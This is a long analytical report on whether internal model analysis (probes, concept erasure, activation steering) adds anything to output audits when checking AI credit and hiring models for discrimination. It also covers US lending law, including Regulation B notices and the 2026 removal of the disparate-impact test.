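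LEACE removes only the linearly decodable information about an attribute, which is a serious problem for amnesic probing of a transformer, whose later layers are nonlinear. If predictions hardly change after LEACE, the network may not use the attribute, or it may use the nonlinear information that remains. A null result is convincing only if strong nonlinear probes also fail to recover the attribute from the erased representations.

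### Language models in hiring and lending

The best-known intervention on a protected attribute in a decision task concerns hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models résumés that differed only in a name signalling race and gender, and asked whether to interview the candidate. With simple instructions warning against bias, interview rates differed little between groups. Adding details about the employer, such as its name and culture, widened the gaps to as much as 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

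They then edited the activations of four open models. At each layer, let $u$ be a unit vector along the difference between the two groups' mean activations, after rescaling, and $b$ the midpoint between the groups' average positions along $u$. The edit moves every activation $v$ to that midpoint:

$$v'=v-(v\cdot u-b)\,u.$$

The team applied this at every token and every layer, for race and gender at once. The gaps usually fell to less than 1 point, and always to less than 2.5. The vectors came from a separate set of invented scenarios, yet they also reduced bias when the only sign of race was membership of a college's alumni network, so they seem to capture something more general than a list of names. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

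The paired résumés largely avoid the confound in loan data because each candidate's qualifications are the same under both names. Erasing race therefore cannot close the gap by removing a difference in qualifications, which makes the experiment good evidence that the models used race. Its main weakness is that the main text includes no comparison with random directions. Editing every layer might narrow the gap by making a model less responsive in general, although average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points in settings without bias.

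An earlier study suggests that such edits may not transfer well. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, searched for a set of directions in which swapping activations between two applicants had the same effect as swapping their names. Averaging over races within these directions reduced bias in the small model Gemma 2B by 37 to 57 percent, but the set covered 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions, so it may well have contained more than race. The method could also fail when the prompt's format changed. If a new prompt format can move a language model's representation of race, new context rows could plausibly do the same in a tabular model.

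Later work supports parts of the hiring result. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that instructions to ignore names and gender also failed with Japanese résumés in all five models tested. No one seems to have independently tested Karvonen and Marks's own edit. The closest test is *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), which did use random directions as a control. Removing a race direction from Qwen3-8B steadily reduced recommendations associated with race, and worked up to 9.2 times as well as telling the model to ignore demographics. However, that comparison used five times the strength needed to delete the direction, so the result combines the effects of removing race and pushing the model the other way.

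Excessive steering strength is a larger problem in the closest study of lending. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave language models 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name suggested a Black or a white person. Approval rates did not differ by race. Inside the main model, Gemma-3-12B, the difference between the two groups' average activations grew until almost the last layer. Adding this difference to the activations for approved white applicants could turn nearly all the approvals into denials. Steering in the opposite direction had much less effect, and the asymmetry was reversed in another model, Qwen2.5.

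Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the hidden information is relevant to decisions. But their steering added between 5 and 40 times the average difference between the groups, far more than a change of name produces. Suppose a third model in the opening example had the score $h_2+\max(0,h_1-10)$. Almost no applicant has an $h_1$ near 10, so almost nobody's score depends on sex. But adding 20 to $h_1$ would raise everyone's score by about 10 points. Strong steering can show that a model could respond to group information under unusual conditions, such as tampering. To test whether ordinary decisions depend on group information, an auditor should erase that information, or steer with $\alpha$ no larger than about 1.

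Some studies draw conclusions about bias from probes alone. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) reports on probes trained to predict from hidden states whether a language model would choose a stereotypical answer. Most of the probes succeeded, and the team concluded that gender bias remains embedded in the model even when step-by-step reasoning improves its answers. But the model computes its answer from those hidden states, so a good probe should predict the answer whatever the reason for the choice.

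In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) measured both encoding and use in Mistral-7B, which he prompted to answer surveys as members of 169 demographic groups. For pairs of attributes such as age and party, he compared the distances between groups inside the model with real differences in their survey answers. The correlation was 0.63 in the best cases. But replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the model's predictions by less than 2 percent of their error. Patching activations layer by layer had the clearest effect for one of the least faithfully represented pairs, and no significant effect in any layer for the most faithfully represented pair.

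## What internal analysis can add to an output audit

Suppose two credit models give the same score to every possible applicant under every possible set of context rows, but only one of them represents sex in its middle layers. No applicant would gain or lose if the lender swapped one model for the other, so it is hard to argue that only one of them discriminates. An auditor who could query a model without limit would also learn how its score responds to every change in every column. By this argument, output audits could reveal any unequal treatment that internal analysis could.

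The argument holds for an auditor with unlimited queries, but no auditor has them. A table with 20 columns, each with ten possible values, allows 10²⁰ different rows for each context. Auditors submit a few thousand rows, and they choose in advance which columns to change and which applicants to compare. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a model without further assumptions.

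An output audit can use a random sample of applicants to estimate the average gap in approval rates with a known margin of error, however complicated the model is. Rare behaviour is harder to rule out. If an auditor tests 3,000 random applicants and finds no improper effect on any of them, up to about 0.1 percent of all applicants could still be affected, at 95 percent confidence, which is about 1,000 people for a lender with a million applicants.

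How a lender reached a decision may also matter legally. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) defines equal treatment as decision logic that does not depend on group membership, directly or through proxies, and notes that a model can equalise approval rates without meeting this standard. But if two models always produce the same outputs, any legal difference between them probably depends on why the lender chose its columns or its model, and the lender's internal documents will show that better than activations will.

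Internal differences without matching output differences are easy to find, at least in language models. In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) had six language models recommend books, films and games. Each user's history appeared in two prompts that differed only in the user's stated gender, age or race. The change in the top-ten list was only weakly correlated with the change in the model's representations (average rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.22). Some users received similar lists from both prompts despite a relatively large internal change, which Lu and colleagues call "silent internal bias".

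Calling this bias seems premature. The two prompts contain different words, so their activations must differ somewhere, and these users received much the same recommendations. Internal analysis adds to an audit only if it points to a difference in outputs that the auditor had missed or could not yet observe.

Internal analysis can also mislead. When Lu and colleagues removed a gender direction from the model Qwen3-32B, the internal difference fell almost eightfold, but the difference between the recommendation lists rose from 0.36 to 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. They report the same conflict in every condition they tested, although three of the six conditions in their summary table were estimated rather than measured.

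### Effects that cancel

Suppose a lender receives applications from two equally large groups, A and B, and half of each group has a low income. It approves the following shares:

| | Low-income half | High-income half | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Group B | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The demographic parity difference is zero, even though the lender treats the groups differently at both income levels. Stratifying by income exposes a 20-point gap against group A in the low-income half and a 20-point gap in its favour in the high-income half. The auditor has to report the two halves separately, because the usual weighted average is also zero:

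$$\tfrac12(0.40-0.60)+\tfrac12(0.80-0.60)=0.$$

An internal test might suggest where to look. Suppose the table has no group column, but the network builds a coordinate $g$ from proxies that is 1 for group A and 0 for group B. Let $s$ be +1 for high incomes and −1 for low ones, and suppose the probability of approval is

$$p=0.60+0.20\,g\,s.$$

An auditor who does not suspect income sets $g$ to its average of 0.5 for everyone. Both groups' overall approval rates stay at 60 percent, but every applicant's approval probability changes by 10 points. In group A, it rises for applicants with low incomes and falls for those with high incomes, and the reverse happens in group B. Checking which columns predict the direction of the change would lead the auditor to income.

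The result depends on the layer. If the network has already multiplied $g$ by $s$ and later layers use only the product, linear erasure does not change the product, because it averages zero in both groups. The test then shows no effect.

No one seems to have used the internal test to find a cancelling effect in a tabular foundation model, so the case for it is theoretical. The case for searching the model's outputs is stronger. With 250 applicants in each of the four cells, a 20-point gap is about 4.6 times its standard error, so an auditor who tested a few dozen columns, including income, would find it.

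Suppose instead that the pattern depended on an unknown pair of columns out of 30. There are 435 possible pairs, and splitting each column at its median divides each pair into four quadrants, for a total of 1,740 to check. With a standard correction for that many tests, an auditor with about 2,400 applicants would still have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20-point gap in a particular quadrant.

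In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) studied this kind of search. Their example is a classifier that approves only black men and white women. If race and sex are independent and evenly split, it approves half of each race and half of each sex, but no black women. They proved that checking every subgroup in a rich family is as hard as a learning problem for which no known algorithm is fast in every case.

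Ordinary learning methods can often find unfairly treated subgroups in real data. Kearns and colleagues used simple regressions to search a crime dataset for such subgroups, defined by weighted combinations of 18 protected attributes. The search requires the decisions, the protected attributes and, for error rates, the true outcomes, but no access to the model's internals.

Such searches are worth the effort because, according to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), common methods for making models fairer often satisfy a fairness criterion for each attribute separately but leave substantial gaps for combinations such as race and sex.

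### Small subgroups

Suppose a subgroup makes up 1 percent of applicants, and the lender approves about 60 percent of everyone else. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point gap in approval rates, an auditor needs roughly 190 members of the subgroup, which requires a sample of about 19,000 applicants.

This shortage also limits internal analysis, because the auditor has to estimate the subgroup's direction in the activations. For example, an auditor might compare a subgroup of 50 members with a much larger group, using a representation of 192 numbers, the size in TabPFN v2. If those numbers vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the estimated difference between group means has a length of about $\sqrt{192/50}$, or 2.0. If the true difference has a length of 1, the estimated direction will typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.45 with the true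 one, so erasing it would remove mostly noise.

An output test that changes a column is less limited by subgroup size. If the table records the attributes that define the subgroup, the auditor can change them for one person and measure the exact effect on that person's score, without sampling error. This works as well for a subgroup of ten people as for one of ten thousand. On these arguments, output audits are better suited to small subgroups, though no study seems to have compared the two approaches on tables.

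### Proxies spread over many columns

Internal analysis is more useful when many columns each carry a little group information. Suppose 20 columns each raise the scores of a typical group member by 0.3 points. An auditor who changes one column at a time and ignores effects below 1 point will flag none of them, although together they add 6 points. If the network combines the 20 columns into a single direction for group, the auditor can erase that direction and measure the whole effect in one experiment, without knowing which columns are involved.

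An outside auditor can get the same 6 points by changing all 20 columns at once, but choosing realistic new values for them is difficult. The encoder built by Marx and colleagues is designed for this, but it needs training on the lender's data, while the tabular foundation model may already have combined the columns. The internal test's advantage is therefore convenience, which it loses if the network never forms a single direction for group. Patching one token at a time is no better than changing one column at a time, as Gupta and colleagues' 50-feature task showed.

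No one has demonstrated the advantage on a real lending table. Interventions on protected attributes in tabular foundation models are also lacking, with one recent exception. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, measured the effect of race on TabPFN v2's predictions and then looked for that effect inside the model. They used two tables with a column for race, one describing 1,686 young children who might have a urinary tract infection and the other describing 6,172 defendants in Florida who might reoffend.

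The team first ran an output audit by changing each person's race and recording the average absolute change in the predicted probability. They then disabled the network's 12 layers one at a time and measured how much of this effect disappeared. Disabling layer 10 removed 1.6 percent of it, disabling layer 9 removed 1.3 percent, and disabling any other layer removed at most 0.4 percent. These reductions add up to at most about 6 percent, perhaps because other layers compensate when one is missing. Disabling layers therefore did little to locate the effect that the team had already detected and measured with the output audit.

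Anderson and colleagues then steered the layer 10 activations along the direction in which changing race had shifted them. They tried four steering vectors on each table. The effect of race shrank in seven of the eight combinations but grew by 16.5 percentage points in the eighth. The largest reduction, 15.4 points, came with a 5.5-point loss of accuracy.

Vectors from one table usually worked on the other, and the team suggests that the network represents race similarly in both. That would be surprising, since the model does not read column names. The steering was also very strong. If the vector had unit length before scaling, as the paper describes, the scaled vector was more than five times as long as a typical normalised activation in TabPFN v2. Adding a vector that long could make the model less responsive to every column, and the paper reports no comparison with random directions.

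### New populations and new context rows

An output audit covers the applicants and context rows in the test. The best evidence that a probe can provide information about future applicants and context rows comes from medical images. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks to interpret chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections. They measured fairness by the gap in error rates between groups, for 16 combinations of a diagnostic task and a protected attribute. In five of these, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was positive but weak.

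The team then compared eight rules for choosing a network using only the Boston data. One rule picked the network with the smallest gap in error rates, and another picked the network whose representations were least useful for predicting a patient's group. Across 42 settings, the second rule led to smaller gaps at the new sites, so the probe provided information about outputs at those sites that the Boston output audit lacked.

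This result deserves weight, but less than its statistics suggest. Yang and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻⁹³, which is far too small to come from 42 settings. They seem to have treated 1,000 random resamples of the settings as independent evidence. The rule helps people choose among many networks, but a lender's auditor usually has only one and wants to know whether it discriminates.

A probe score alone is poor evidence of whether a model relies on an attribute. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, compared X-ray models trained on two versions of the same data. They removed the age differences between patients with and without fluid around the lungs from one version and exaggerated them in the other. Among models from which a probe could predict age to within about nine years on average, performance differed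 by 1.6 percent per decade of age for those trained on the first version and by 47 percent for those trained on the second.

Brown and colleagues therefore trained 125 models on each version, varying the amount of age information in their representations, and checked whether unfairness rose with that amount. It did with the exaggerated data (rank correlation 0.67) but not with the balanced data. A skin-disease model represented age strongly and was much worse at recognising acne in older patients, yet changing the amount of age information did not significantly change the unfairness. The p-value was 0.07, so age may still have played some part. An auditor with only a probe and an output audit would probably have attributed the unfairness to the age information.

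Repeating this experiment with a large tabular foundation model would mean pretraining it many times, but output audits are unusually easy to repeat on these models. An auditor can replace the context with last year's loans, or leave out some borrowers, and run the same applicants again. Liu and Khalil needed only outputs to measure how a biased sample of context rows changed TabPFN's parity gap. The gap widened on two of their four datasets, though barely on one of them, and narrowed on the other two. No one seems to have tested whether a probe's results under one context predict the parity gap under another, which would be the closest equivalent of the X-ray result.

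### Missing group labels

Training a probe to detect race or sex requires data on people whose race or sex is already labeled, so probes do not solve the problem of missing labels. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), a companion to Datta and colleagues' work on proxies, acknowledges that auditors may have to infer the protected attribute before they can search a program for proxies.

Inferred labels can make a probe's results very misleading. Suppose an auditor labels everyone in Northside a group member and everyone in Southside a non-member. If the network retains postcode, the probe reaches an AUC of 1.0, although no classifier could predict true membership from postcode with an AUC above 0.80. The probe's score shows only that the network represents where people live. Output audits that use inferred race have their own errors, and *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness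 Audits* recommends treating their results as a diagnostic and not a definitive measure of discrimination. Sharma suggests lowering the threshold for tests of single columns, because inferred labels pull the group's share in each region toward the average.

A survey that records the true group of some applicants would help both approaches. It could also remove the error that Chen and colleagues found in probability-weighted estimates. If the auditor estimates group membership from all of the model's input columns, applicants whom the auditor cannot tell apart also receive identical scores, so decisions among them cannot depend on group. The estimates must be well calibrated, and the survey must represent all applicants. The auditor could use the model's final representation of each applicant instead of the columns, because it also determines the score, but would gain no information by doing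 so.

### Access, cost and false alarms

Internal tests demand more of the auditor than most output tests do, and they add ways to go wrong:

| | Output audit | Probe | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access with open weights | The model and the lender's context rows | The same, plus saved activations | The same, plus code that changes activations |
| Access through a hosted service | Ordinary queries | The vendor must release activations or run the probe | The vendor must run the altered network |
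| Group labels | Needed to compare groups, but not to change a column | Needed | Usually needed to find the direction |
| Main cost | Collecting labels and outcomes | Labels, and a new probe for each context | About a million predictions per layer, with 1,000 people and 999 random directions |
| Expertise | Statistics | Machine learning | Research experience with the particular network |
| Main source of false alarms | Chance gaps among many subgroups, or wrongly inferred race | Information that the model does not use | Loss of legitimate risk information, or damage to the network |

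Expertise may be the scarcest of these. Gupta and colleagues believed their patching experiments, published in June 2026, were the first causal study of a tabular foundation model's internal mechanisms, so a bank would struggle to hire someone with years of experience in the subject.

Probes are especially prone to false alarms on wide tables. Datta and colleagues observe that, with enough input columns, almost any protected attribute will probably be predictable from them. They therefore count something as a proxy only if the protected attribute also predicts it, which a probe does not test.

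Casper and colleagues argue generally for giving auditors more than query access. They distinguish black-box access, which allows only queries, from white-box access to the weights and activations, and call partial access "grey-box". They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" information, such as training data, code and the developer's own test results. They argue that white-box methods find failures that ordinary test inputs miss, help trace faults to particular components and can provide evidence that a problem is absent.

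Most of their evidence concerns attacks on language and vision models and the recovery of hidden capabilities through further training. On discrimination, they make the narrower point that a system can pass simple statistical tests while its reasoning remains biased. They also suggest that an auditor could rule out that a model depends on users' politics if no classifier could detect politics in its representations. Hai and Li's later work on underpowered probes makes a classifier's failure to detect politics look like weaker evidence than it did in 2024.

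*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on queries. It describes black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because queries work with any kind of model and show how the system will behave. An internal study of TabPFN, by contrast, may not describe the distilled model that a bank uses. Neither position treats queries as sufficient for every purpose, so the two are compatible. Developers can tune a model to pass an audit if they know its tests in advance.

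For tabular foundation models, the most important outside-the-box information is the context, the rows the model receives as examples. A lender's hosted scoring service might answer any query about an applicant without revealing which past borrowers are in the context. An auditor who has those rows and can query the underlying model can test how the scores depend on past outcomes.

Internal tests are fairly simple to run on models with open weights. Researchers can download TabPFN v2, and Kenfack and colleagues have released trained versions of FairTFM. For hosted models, Casper and colleagues suggest an interface that lets auditors run internal tests but not copy the weights. Auditors could develop the tests on a mock version of the model, then submit them to run on the real one. For a tabular model, the mock version would need the same architecture as the real one, because a test written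 for the cell tokens of TabPFN v2 would not work on the row vectors of TabPFN-3. Auditors could also work on the developer's premises, much as nuclear inspectors work on site, under confidentiality and conflict-of-interest rules like those for financial auditors.

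## Explanation and discrimination rules in lending

In both the United States and the European Union, a lender that turns down a consumer usually has to explain why. The explanation covers the facts that counted against the applicant, but rarely why those facts predict default. A notice that lists weekly working hours can therefore be accurate and complete even if the model uses hours to distinguish women from men. Only discrimination law deals with proxies directly. Since July 2026, the main US credit regulation has required proof of intent to discriminate, but EU law does not.

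### Adverse action notices in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in every aspect of a credit transaction. Congress passed it in 1974 to cover sex and marital status, and in 1976 added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the use of rights under consumer credit law. The CFPB's Regulation B contains the detailed rules.

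Under Regulation B, a lender takes "adverse action" when it refuses an application or a request for a higher limit. Closing an account or worsening its terms also counts, unless the lender does the same to most similar accounts. The lender must then notify the applicant, normally within 30 days, and the notice must either state the reasons or explain how to request them. An applicant who accepts a counteroffer, such as a smaller loan, has no right to a notice.

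The lender must give the specific, principal reasons for its decision. It cannot just say that the applicant fell short of internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the CFPB's official commentary, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, and a lender with a scoring system may not omit any factor that was a principal reason. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but doubts that more than four would help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice reveals little about proxies.

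The CFPB applied these requirements to complex models in two circulars. In May 2022 it told lenders not to use a model so complex that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. It also warned that methods that explain a model after the fact only approximate it, so lenders have to check the approximation. In September 2023 it said that a lender may not choose the closest reason from Regulation B's checklist of sample reasons when the real reason is different or more specific.

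The CFPB can withdraw guidance such as circulars quickly, as it did with 67 guidance documents in May 2025. These two circulars only interpreted section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which applies to every model, so whether a lender can still cite them as the agency's policy matters less than it might seem. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article by the advocacy group National Consumer Law Center, lists section 1002.9 among the provisions that the CFPB left alone when it amended the regulation in April 2026.

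If a consumer report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to identify the company that supplied it. According to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), a borrower refused credit because of rental history therefore has different rights depending on how the lender obtained the record.

### A sample refusal

Applicant F in the first loan table works 24 hours a week. In this hypothetical case, her lender is American and refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 20 percent, and the model predicts a 30 percent risk for her. The table has no column for sex.

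The CFPB's commentary describes two acceptable ways of choosing reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for all applicants or for those who only just qualified. Both methods suit scorecards, which assign separate points to each factor. A tabular foundation model doesn't, so the lender has to estimate the points, for instance with Shapley attributions, which divide a score among the columns. The figures below are invented and are in percentage points of default risk.

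| | March, compared with all applicants | March, compared with applicants who just qualified | April, compared with all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk in the comparison group | 12 | 19 | 12 |
| Weekly hours | +9 | +3 | +2 |
| Income | +6 | +5 | +7 |
| Loan amount | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Years in job | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| F's predicted risk | 30 | 30 | 24 |

When F is compared with all March applicants, her short working hours count against her most, followed by her income. Income counts against her most when she is compared with applicants who only just qualified, because they also tend to work short hours. A notice naming both factors would be accurate under either method.

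Regulation B's sample checklist has no entry for weekly hours. The closest entry, "temporary or irregular employment", would be false if F has a permanent part-time job, so the lender should instead write something like "number of hours worked per week".

In April the lender replaces its context rows with newer loans, including many to part-time workers who repaid. F applies again with the same details, and the network's weights have not changed, but her predicted risk falls to 24 percent. The lender still refuses her, now mainly because of her income. If she had spent the month looking for longer hours because of the March notice, she would have been trying to fix something that was no longer the main reason for her refusal.

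The reasons in each notice are accurate only for the context used in the decision, so the lender has to calculate them with the same context rows, random seed and data preparation. Regulation B requires lenders to keep the information they used to evaluate a consumer application for 25 months. It is unclear whether that information includes the thousands of other people's loans in the context, but a lender that discarded them could not reproduce F's score or defend its reasons.

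F's score also depends on which past borrowers the network matched her to. Telling her "You resemble people who defaulted" would be true but probably too vague for Regulation B, because it doesn't name any factor in her application.

Suppose an auditor erases information about sex from the model's activations and F's March risk falls to 19 percent, low enough for a loan. The lender's notice would probably still list hours and income, since those are the factors the lender scored. F would not learn about the drop in risk, which is the only result that suggests discrimination.

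### The 2026 change to Regulation B

For almost fifty years, Regulation B also recognised disparate impact, under the name "effects test". A lender could defend a practice on the grounds that it met a legitimate business need and that no less harmful practice could reasonably meet that need equally well.

The CFPB's final rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on April 22 and effective July 21, removed the effects test from Regulation B. The regulation now states that the Act does not provide for such a test. The CFPB also deleted a comment warning that neutral factors in credit scoring systems could be challenged under the test.

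Disparate treatment remains unlawful, including some uses of proxies. Under the new commentary, which NCLC reproduces, a neutral criterion violates the Act only to the extent that it functions as a proxy and is "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. A lender that picks postcodes to exclude a racial group therefore still breaks the law, but at least on the CFPB's reading, a lender does not break it if a model finds the same pattern in its context rows without anyone intending it. Much of what Prince and Schwarcz call proxy discrimination, which requires no intent, falls outside the regulation.

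The CFPB bases its legal argument on the wording of ECOA. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which forbids a seller or landlord to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The Court took this phrase to refer to the consequences of an action. ECOA forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and the other protected characteristics, and the CFPB does not read those words as referring to consequences.

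The weak point in the CFPB's argument is that the Fair Housing Act's section on home loans has no wording about consequences either, yet the Court allowed disparate-impact claims under it. The CFPB replies that this section exempts property appraisers, which would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination, and that ECOA has no similar exemption. That difference is real, but the CFPB acknowledges that the Court explained its ruling on the home-loan section very briefly, so a judge could easily read the ruling more broadly.

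Critics also rely on a 1976 Senate report, which said that courts were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB considers the report insufficient because the Act's text does not mention effects. It counts two federal appeals courts that have found that ECOA covers disparate impact and two that have assumed it does, and says none of them analysed the text closely. The Supreme Court has not decided the question, and since 2024 judges have not had to defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB.

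The rule's merits as policy are also disputed. The CFPB worries that lenders facing liability for effects will consider race and sex to protect themselves, and will avoid innovations whose effects they cannot predict. Kaplinsky (2026), in *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, praises the rule as a disciplined return to the statute's text and rigorous evidence. Other supporters told the CFPB that examiners had applied the old test inconsistently.

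Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change. Many opponents argued that intentional discrimination is hard to prove, especially when an automated model makes the decision. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* gives the example of a lending algorithm that weights ZIP code, which can disadvantage applicants of colour because of residential segregation. The objection is particularly strong for tabular foundation models because nobody decides how much ZIP code should count when the model predicts from context rows, whereas someone at the lender at least approves the points for each ZIP code in a traditional scorecard.

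The new wording may also create a risk for lenders that try to make their models fairer, because it covers advantaging people as well as disadvantaging them. FairTFM and concept erasure both use a protected attribute to change how a model scores people. In the earlier example, erasing group information gave loans to some Northside customers and took loans away from some Southside customers. An applicant denied a loan because of such a change might claim disparate treatment. A lender could defend itself more easily if it had removed the model's reliance on race than if it had adjusted scores until approval rates matched.

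The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued the CFPB in the federal court for the District of Columbia to have the rule set aside. According to NCLC, the Alliance alleges that the rule conflicts with the Act, that the CFPB analysed costs and benefits inadequately and skipped a required small-business review, and that the CFPB's acting director lacked authority. The Alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case.

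### Where effects still count

Disparate-impact claims are still possible under other laws, depending on the type of loan. The Fair Housing Act covers loans to buy, improve or maintain a home and loans secured by one. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but NCLC points out that borrowers can still bring claims because these rest on the Supreme Court's decision.

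State law matters more for credit cards, car loans and personal loans. Every state except Mississippi has some law against credit discrimination, and NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong ones. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in writing that state law can cover disparate impact. Maryland codified protection against discriminatory effects in housing in May 2026. So a national lender that uses one model everywhere still has good reason to measure gaps in approval rates.

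The laws only partly overlap. The Fair Housing Act, for example, does not prohibit age discrimination. If courts accept the CFPB's reading of ECOA, older applicants harmed by a mortgage model's use of a neutral column would have to rely on state law.

Age also has an unusual position within ECOA, because lenders may use it openly in a scoring system that is "empirically derived" and statistically sound. Regulation B attaches a condition to this permission. The system may not treat applicants aged 62 or over less favourably on account of age than the younger age group it favours most. An auditor can check this from the outside by changing the age entry and nothing else:

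$$f(x,\text{age}\ge 62)\le \min_{\text{younger ages}} f(x,\text{age}),$$

where $f$ is the predicted risk of default. Because a tabular foundation model has no fixed number of points for age, the result can vary with the applicant's other features and with the context rows. A lender would need to repeat the check for many applicants and after every refresh.

It is also debatable whether such a model counts as empirically derived. Regulation B requires a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonable period before the decision. TabPFN-3's weights come from training on artificial tables, so the lender would have to argue that the context rows supply the comparison. That reading seems sensible because the forward pass does compare past borrowers, but the definition long predates such models.

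### Whether an internal test can show intent

Under the new commentary, a plaintiff must prove both that a criterion functions as a proxy and that someone intended it to. Internal tests mostly concern how the model functions.

A well-controlled erasure test can provide evidence that the lender's model relies on sex, but a probe that recovers sex from the model cannot. Neither result shows that anyone wanted scores to depend on sex, because the lender's staff chose the columns, the context rows and the model, but not the direction for sex that formed in the activations.

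A court may learn more from what staff do after seeing the result. For example, analysts might report that the model relies on race through employer and postcode, and that another model is equally accurate without doing so. If managers then keep the original model without giving a reason, they do so knowing that it relies on race.

In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about hiring preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court held that knowing that a policy would harm women did not amount to a discriminatory purpose. The state must have acted at least partly because of the harm, not merely in spite of it. If this standard applied to the lender, the March report alone would not prove intent. A court might still infer intent if the managers had no plausible business reason for rejecting the alternative.

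A plaintiff could also quote the CFPB to argue that knowledge alone proves disparate treatment. Under ECOA, courts must consider how far a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, and critics argued that this implies some violations are unintentional. The CFPB answered that the phrase might only distinguish degrees of intentional conduct, such as purposeful and knowing, and that even reckless disregard for the law is a form of intentional behaviour. A lender that ignores a clear erasure result looks to be acting at least knowingly. However, the passage concerns the penalty for a violation and reckless disregard of the law, not of a model's effects, so it gives this argument only limited support.

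An internal test is more realistic as one piece of evidence among several. One industry commenter told the CFPB that elements of a disparate-impact claim could still help prove disparate treatment, for example when a lender adopts a neutral policy for a discriminatory reason. An erasure result could be combined with emails about which customers the lender wanted, or with records showing that the lender added a column even though it did not improve accuracy. An output audit that found the same reliance would be just as good evidence of what managers knew, and a judge would find it easier to follow.

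A lender might want to cite a negative result in its defence. But even if the test was sensitive enough to be convincing, someone who chose a column in order to exclude a group could be liable for that choice, whatever the activations contained.

### Collecting race data and protecting the results

If test results can help a plaintiff, a lender has a reason not to test. The law also limits its ability to collect protected-attribute labels. Outside home lending, Regulation B generally forbids lenders from asking applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Mortgage lenders must request some of this information so that regulators can monitor them. Congress has also required data collection for small-business lending, and lenders must comply with the CFPB's revised rule by January 1, 2028. For most car loans, credit cards and personal loans, a lender that wants to test must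 infer race or use a narrow exception.

That exception is the self-test, which lets a lender ask about protected attributes in a study designed specifically to check its own compliance with ECOA, provided the study produces facts that it could not get from its loan or application files. The results are then privileged, so agencies and private plaintiffs generally cannot obtain them or use them as evidence. If the study shows that a violation probably occurred, the lender keeps the privilege only if it takes appropriate corrective action. It loses the privilege if it voluntarily discloses the results or relies on them in its defence. The privilege does not cover whether a test took place or what method the lender used.

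The privilege requires an analysis to create new facts. A survey in which past borrowers report their race clearly does this. A probe trained on race that the lender inferred from surnames and addresses probably does not, because everything it uses comes from existing files. An erasure test is harder to classify, because the altered scores appear in no file but the lender can calculate them from its files. A lender that wants the privilege would be safer building its probes and interventions around a survey, which would also give it better labels.

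Industry commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may still estimate their applicants' demographic make-up to test for discriminatory effects, partly because the Fair Housing Act and state laws still make lenders liable for such effects.

### Bank supervisors and Barr's warning

Banks also answer to supervisors, who can question a model without waiting for an applicant to sue. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) set out their basic approach to model risk in guidance first issued in 2011. People independent of the developers should test a model's design, data and results, and the bank should monitor the model in use, even if it bought the model. Validation of a tabular foundation model should treat a new set of context rows as a change to the model, since new rows can alter both the scores and the reasons for refusals. PYMNTS reports that the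 OCC is now giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI.

According to the same article, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in November 2026 that an applicant's rent and job history can act as a proxy and so lead to unfair lending. Lenders use these records to assess people with little credit history.

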